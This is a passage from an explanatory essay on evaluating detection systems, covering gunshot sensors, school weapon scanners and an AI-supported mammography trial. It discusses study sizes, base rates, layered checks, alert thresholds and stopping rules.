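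Calls are a poor measure of harm here because sensors may lead residents to stop calling, as may have happened in Pittsburgh. The results for Winston-Salem and Cincinnati are harder to dismiss. Police there may have made better use of the alerts, or the comparison areas may have differed in some way the researchers couldn't measure. Piza, summarising the work in Chicago and Kansas City, reports that officers stopped closer to the scene and recovered more guns, but did not solve a larger share of gun crimes. Based on these results, a city should expect sensors to help police collect evidence, but should not count on fewer shootings.

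Another study, of 68 large counties, found no significant difference in gun homicides, but its researchers did not know which areas the sensors covered. If sensors covered 5% of a county's homicides and prevented a fifth of those, the county's total would fall by only 1%, a change far too small to detect.

Chicago could have gathered much stronger evidence at little extra cost. The city was going to add sensors in stages anyway, so it could have chosen the order of the districts by lottery and used the districts still waiting for sensors as a randomised comparison group.

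### How many schools a comparison would need

Serious violence is far rarer in a school than in a police district. The K-12 School Shooting Database recorded 336 incidents in the United States in 2024, including cases where someone brandished a gun or a bullet hit school property. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so that is about one incident per 300 schools a year.

If scanners halved the rate of attacks, researchers would need about 14,000 school-years of data with scanners and another 14,000 without to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Education Week (2026) reports that 6.2% of high schools and 4.2% of middle schools check pupils with metal detectors every day. If about 2,000 schools do so, the study would take seven years, or 70 years for attacks ten times rarer.

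A study limited to more violent areas could be smaller, because the events it counts are more common there. But schools that install scanners probably have more violence to begin with, so comparing them with other schools could make the scanners look harmful.

Researchers can get an answer sooner by studying something more common, such as how many pupils carry weapons. They could survey pupils anonymously, or search small random samples of pupils at schools with and without scanners. A fall in weapon carrying would be encouraging but would not prove that fewer pupils were getting hurt.

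### A randomised trial of 106,000 women

In a randomised trial, chance determines which people or places get the detector, so the groups differ systematically only in whether they have it. The fullest example for an uncommon condition is the Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the software marking suspicious areas.

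The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so their number is a better guide to harm than the number of cancers found at screening. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

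| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The improvement in the detection rate was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not, because very few of the 106,000 women had one. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the software group and 93 in the control group. If the software made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction, the trial would have needed nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as it had. Deaths from breast cancer are even rarer and take years to occur.

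The trial's designers set out to show that the software was not much worse, and fixed the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the software passed. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A hospital can reasonably adopt a system that is about as safe and takes much less labour, even if nobody has shown that it saves lives.

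The results also show why a higher detection rate doesn't guarantee less harm. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the software group. If all of those would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, interval cancers would have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000. They fell by 0.21, and the upper end of the confidence interval for that drop was 0.70. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have been diagnosed later or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic, noting that most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early probably helps many of the women, but this trial didn't follow them for long enough to show it.

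Researchers could calculate a detection rate only because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. Doctors diagnosed these cancers over the next two years, and the researchers counted them as misses. Missed guns usually go undiscovered, so researchers can't count them the same way.

### Why medical screening has an advantage

The likelihood ratio of the mammogram readings in the software group was about 54 (80.5% ÷ 1.5%), lower than the imaginary weapon scanner's 90. But about 30% of the women called back had cancer, whereas fewer than 0.1% of the people who set off the scanner had a weapon, because the base rate of cancer was much higher. About eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening or later symptoms revealed, roughly 800 times the rate of weapons in the scanner example.

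Doctors can also check an alert. They take more images of a woman with a suspicious mammogram and, if doubt remains, examine a tissue sample under a microscope. They do not remove a breast because of a mammogram alone. Many programmes also check the result before calling a woman back. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a conference may settle disagreements. False alarms still cause anxiety and unnecessary procedures.

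A follow-up test can be especially useful if it measures something different from the first test. Dense breast tissue hides tumours on a mammogram but not on an MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Dutch trial in which inviting women for MRI halved their interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds).

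For a weapon scanner, the closest equivalent to a biopsy is a bag search. Other detectors have no check as reliable. Police can't confirm most gunshot alerts, and no test can establish whether a chatbot user intends to carry out a plan. Some alerts also can't wait several days for confirmation, as a biopsy patient can. When a camera detects a drawn gun, there are only seconds to check the alert.

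### Adding a second check for one million people

Suppose that everyone who sets off the scanner in the million-person example goes through a second check, which detects 95% of weapons and wrongly flags 1% of other people. If the two checks make their errors independently, the results are:

| | After the scanner | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons flagged | 9 | 8.55 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
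| Total alerts | about 10,009 | about 109 |
| Precision | 0.09% | about 8% |
| Overall detection rate | 90% | 85.5% |

The second check removes about 99% of the alerts and makes the remaining ones nearly 90 times as likely to be correct, but it raises the expected number of missed weapons from 1 to 1.45 per million people. The odds formula gives the same precision: 1:100,000 × 90 × 95 is about 1:12.

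Most of the improvement disappears if the same things cause false alarms in both checks. Suppose that 5% of the people who cause false alarms at the scanner carry an object, such as a large musical instrument, that always sets off the second check too. They add 500 false alarms to the 95 from the rest, and precision drops to 1.4%. If the second check is another metal scanner and repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 remain and precision is under 0.2%.

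Shared misses matter less in this arrangement. If both checks miss plastic guns, the weapons that reach the second check are mostly metal, and it finds nearly all of them. The overall detection rate then rises towards 90%, but can't exceed it.

Shared misses do matter if a school uses the second check to catch weapons that the scanner missed. If everyone went through both checks, staff acted on either alert, and the checks' errors were independent, the detection rate would be 99.5%, with about 20,000 false alarms. If the second check instead missed every weapon that the scanner missed, the detection rate would stay at 90%.

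A buyer therefore needs to test the checks together rather than rely on the two suppliers' separate error rates. The most direct way is to take people who wrongly set off the scanner, send them through the second check with everything they were carrying, and count how many set that off too.

A human reviewer can also share the software's errors. A reviewer who sees the same dark, blurred picture has little new information, while a second camera may show the object from a better angle. Knowing that the software raised an alert can also influence the reviewer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the ScreenTrustCAD study prevented this by hiding the software's results from radiologists until they had finished reading. A camera operator could mix flagged pictures with harmless ones so that reviewers don't know which raised an alert, which would also make careless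 approvals easier to detect.

### Setting the threshold by staff time

When staff don't have time to check every alert, raising the threshold can help them find more weapons. Suppose that guards can check 1,000 alerts per million visitors, but the scanner raises 10,009. If they check one alert in ten at random, they will find 0.9 weapons on average. If they raise the threshold until the scanner flags only about 1,000 people, it will still flag about seven of the ten weapons in the bell-curve model, and the guards will have time to check every alert. The school then finds nearly eight times as many weapons, even though the scanner detects fewer.

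The busiest part of the day usually sets the limit. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, another district in the Wi-AI pilot, told Reese that about 1,000 pupils have to get through one or two high school entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one guard could handle the ten alerts if each took a minute. At 23%, the rate in Dorchester County's schools, the school would need at least ten guards to handle 230 alerts. With fewer guards, the queue would grow or the searches would become careless.

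A school should set the threshold at the lowest level at which its staff can handle the alarms or the level given by the cost rule, whichever is higher. If staff shortages force the threshold so high that the scanner misses most weapons, the school should hire more people or do without the scanner.

### Matching the response to the probability

An alert doesn't have to trigger the strongest response available. At Upper Darby's high school, a pupil who sets off the detector can take items out of the backpack and walk through again, and staff search the bag only if the detector alarms a second time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). On the morning the newspaper visited, about 15 pupils were waiting for a search and staff found no weapons. Being delayed and searched is an inconvenience, but a much smaller one than meeting armed police.

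The same approach applied to the million visitors might look like this:

| Evidence so far | People | Chance of a weapon | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | Walk through the scanner |
| The scanner alerts | about 10,009 | 0.09% | Second check |
| Both checks alert | about 109 | about 8% | Search by trained staff, in private |
| Staff see a gun | up to 9 | Close to 100% | Call armed police |

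Even after two alerts, 11 people in 12 are unarmed. An armed response at that stage would put about 100 unarmed people at risk, and waiting for the search would rarely do much harm, because a hidden weapon is not yet in anyone's hand. But if a camera seems to show a drawn gun, reviewers have to look at once, and the school can meanwhile take steps that do little harm if the alert is false, such as locking nearby doors.

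Someone also has to be ready to carry out each step. Two Seattle high schools are preparing to pilot weapon detectors. In *SPS Weapons Detector Pilot Questions*, Letchner asks whose job it is to step in "when the detectors flash red", what training they have, and whether they may search a pupil's clothing. A school that can't answer these questions isn't ready to use a detector, however accurate it is.

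### Making sure a cancelled alert stops

At Kenwood High School, police arrived after reviewers had cancelled the alert. Even rare failures of this kind matter when there are many alerts. If one cancellation in 1,000 fails, the scanner's 10,000 false alarms will lead to about ten mistaken police responses, more than the weapons it finds.

The safest design sends an unconfirmed alert only to the people who check it. Principals and police are told only after a reviewer confirms it, so most false alarms never need cancelling outside the review team. If a school decides to alert others sooner, a cancellation should replace the original alert on every screen, not arrive as a separate text message. Police dispatchers should ask the reviewers for the alert's current status before sending officers, and again while officers are on their way.

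If reviewers take two minutes to check an alert before the notice goes out, principals and police learn of a real gun two minutes later. Schools can shorten this delay by keeping enough reviewers on duty to look at each alert within seconds, and should measure it during drills.

### Comparing with other uses of the money

A detector may reduce harm and still be a poor purchase if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. According to the National Institute of Justice, Chicago's gunshot sensors cost between $8.8 million and $12.3 million a year and detected 85,572 apparent gunfire incidents from February 2017 to the end of 2019. At full coverage prices, each detection cost roughly $300 to $420. If 9.1% of detections led to evidence of a gun crime, the rate in the city's later audit, each of those cost about $3,300 to $4,600, before counting officers' time. The value of that spending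 depends on what the evidence achieved, and the comparison studies found no fall in shootings.

A school can estimate how large a benefit would justify a detector's price. Hempfield's agreement for Wi-AI set a fee of $60,000 a year. If an average school has one gun incident every 300 years and the detector prevents half of them, the fee comes to $36 million for each incident prevented. The figure would be several times lower at a school with several times the average risk. But most incidents in that broad count are much less serious than a massacre, so the district should also consider other uses for the $60,000, such as paying most of a counsellor's salary or funding a system for pupils to report threats. It needs evidence for those options too, and should compare them all on the same outcome.

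Grants can make a purchase look free. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that a federal safety grant covers the full $121,000 for walk-through detectors at the district's five elementary schools. If the district could spend the grant only on equipment, buying detectors didn't take money from counsellors, but the district could have bought other equipment instead, such as better locks. The grant also may not cover the staff needed to search bags every morning for years.

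### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a school has paid for a detector, almost any result can look like success. Upper Darby's superintendent said that staff had found no guns on anyone since September 2024, when they found one. That could mean the scanners deterred pupils, they missed some guns, or nobody would have brought one anyway. If staff had found two more guns, the district could have presented that as proof that the scanners worked.

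Finding no weapons is weak evidence for or against a scanner. With 1,000 pupils, 180 school days and one weapon per 100,000 entries, a school would expect 1.8 weapons a year. A scanner that detects 90% of them would still find none in about one year out of five.

Before the trial starts, the school should therefore write down which results would make it stop. It can base the rule for misses on planted test guns. For example, it could send 30 different guns through the scanner, hidden in different ways, and end the deployment if the scanner misses five or more.

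| True detection rate | Chance that the rule ends the deployment |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 70% | 97% |

A rule for false alarms needs much less time. A school with 1,000 pupils would expect about 50 false alarms in its first week at a rate of 1% and about 200 at 4%, so a few days are enough to tell the two rates apart. Some limits should apply to the staff as well as the detector. A school might suspend the detector after a single armed response to a cancelled alert, and end the deployment if the queue regularly makes pupils late.

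The Swedish trial shows how to combine such limits with a long study. The researchers set the 20% margin and planned a safety check partway through. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the check covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not got worse, which was enough for the trial to continue safely.

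Hempfield's contract had a similar safeguard. CurvePoint's chief executive said in 2025 that schools would sign up fully only if Wi-AI met certain performance targets. Because the district never put the system into full service, it could leave without losing its money. A school that signs a five-year contract before evaluating the system has much less freedom to act on what it learns. Buyers should ask for a refund clause tied to written limits, with the school or an outside evaluator counting the errors. The contract should also end automatically unless the board votes to renew it after seeing the results.
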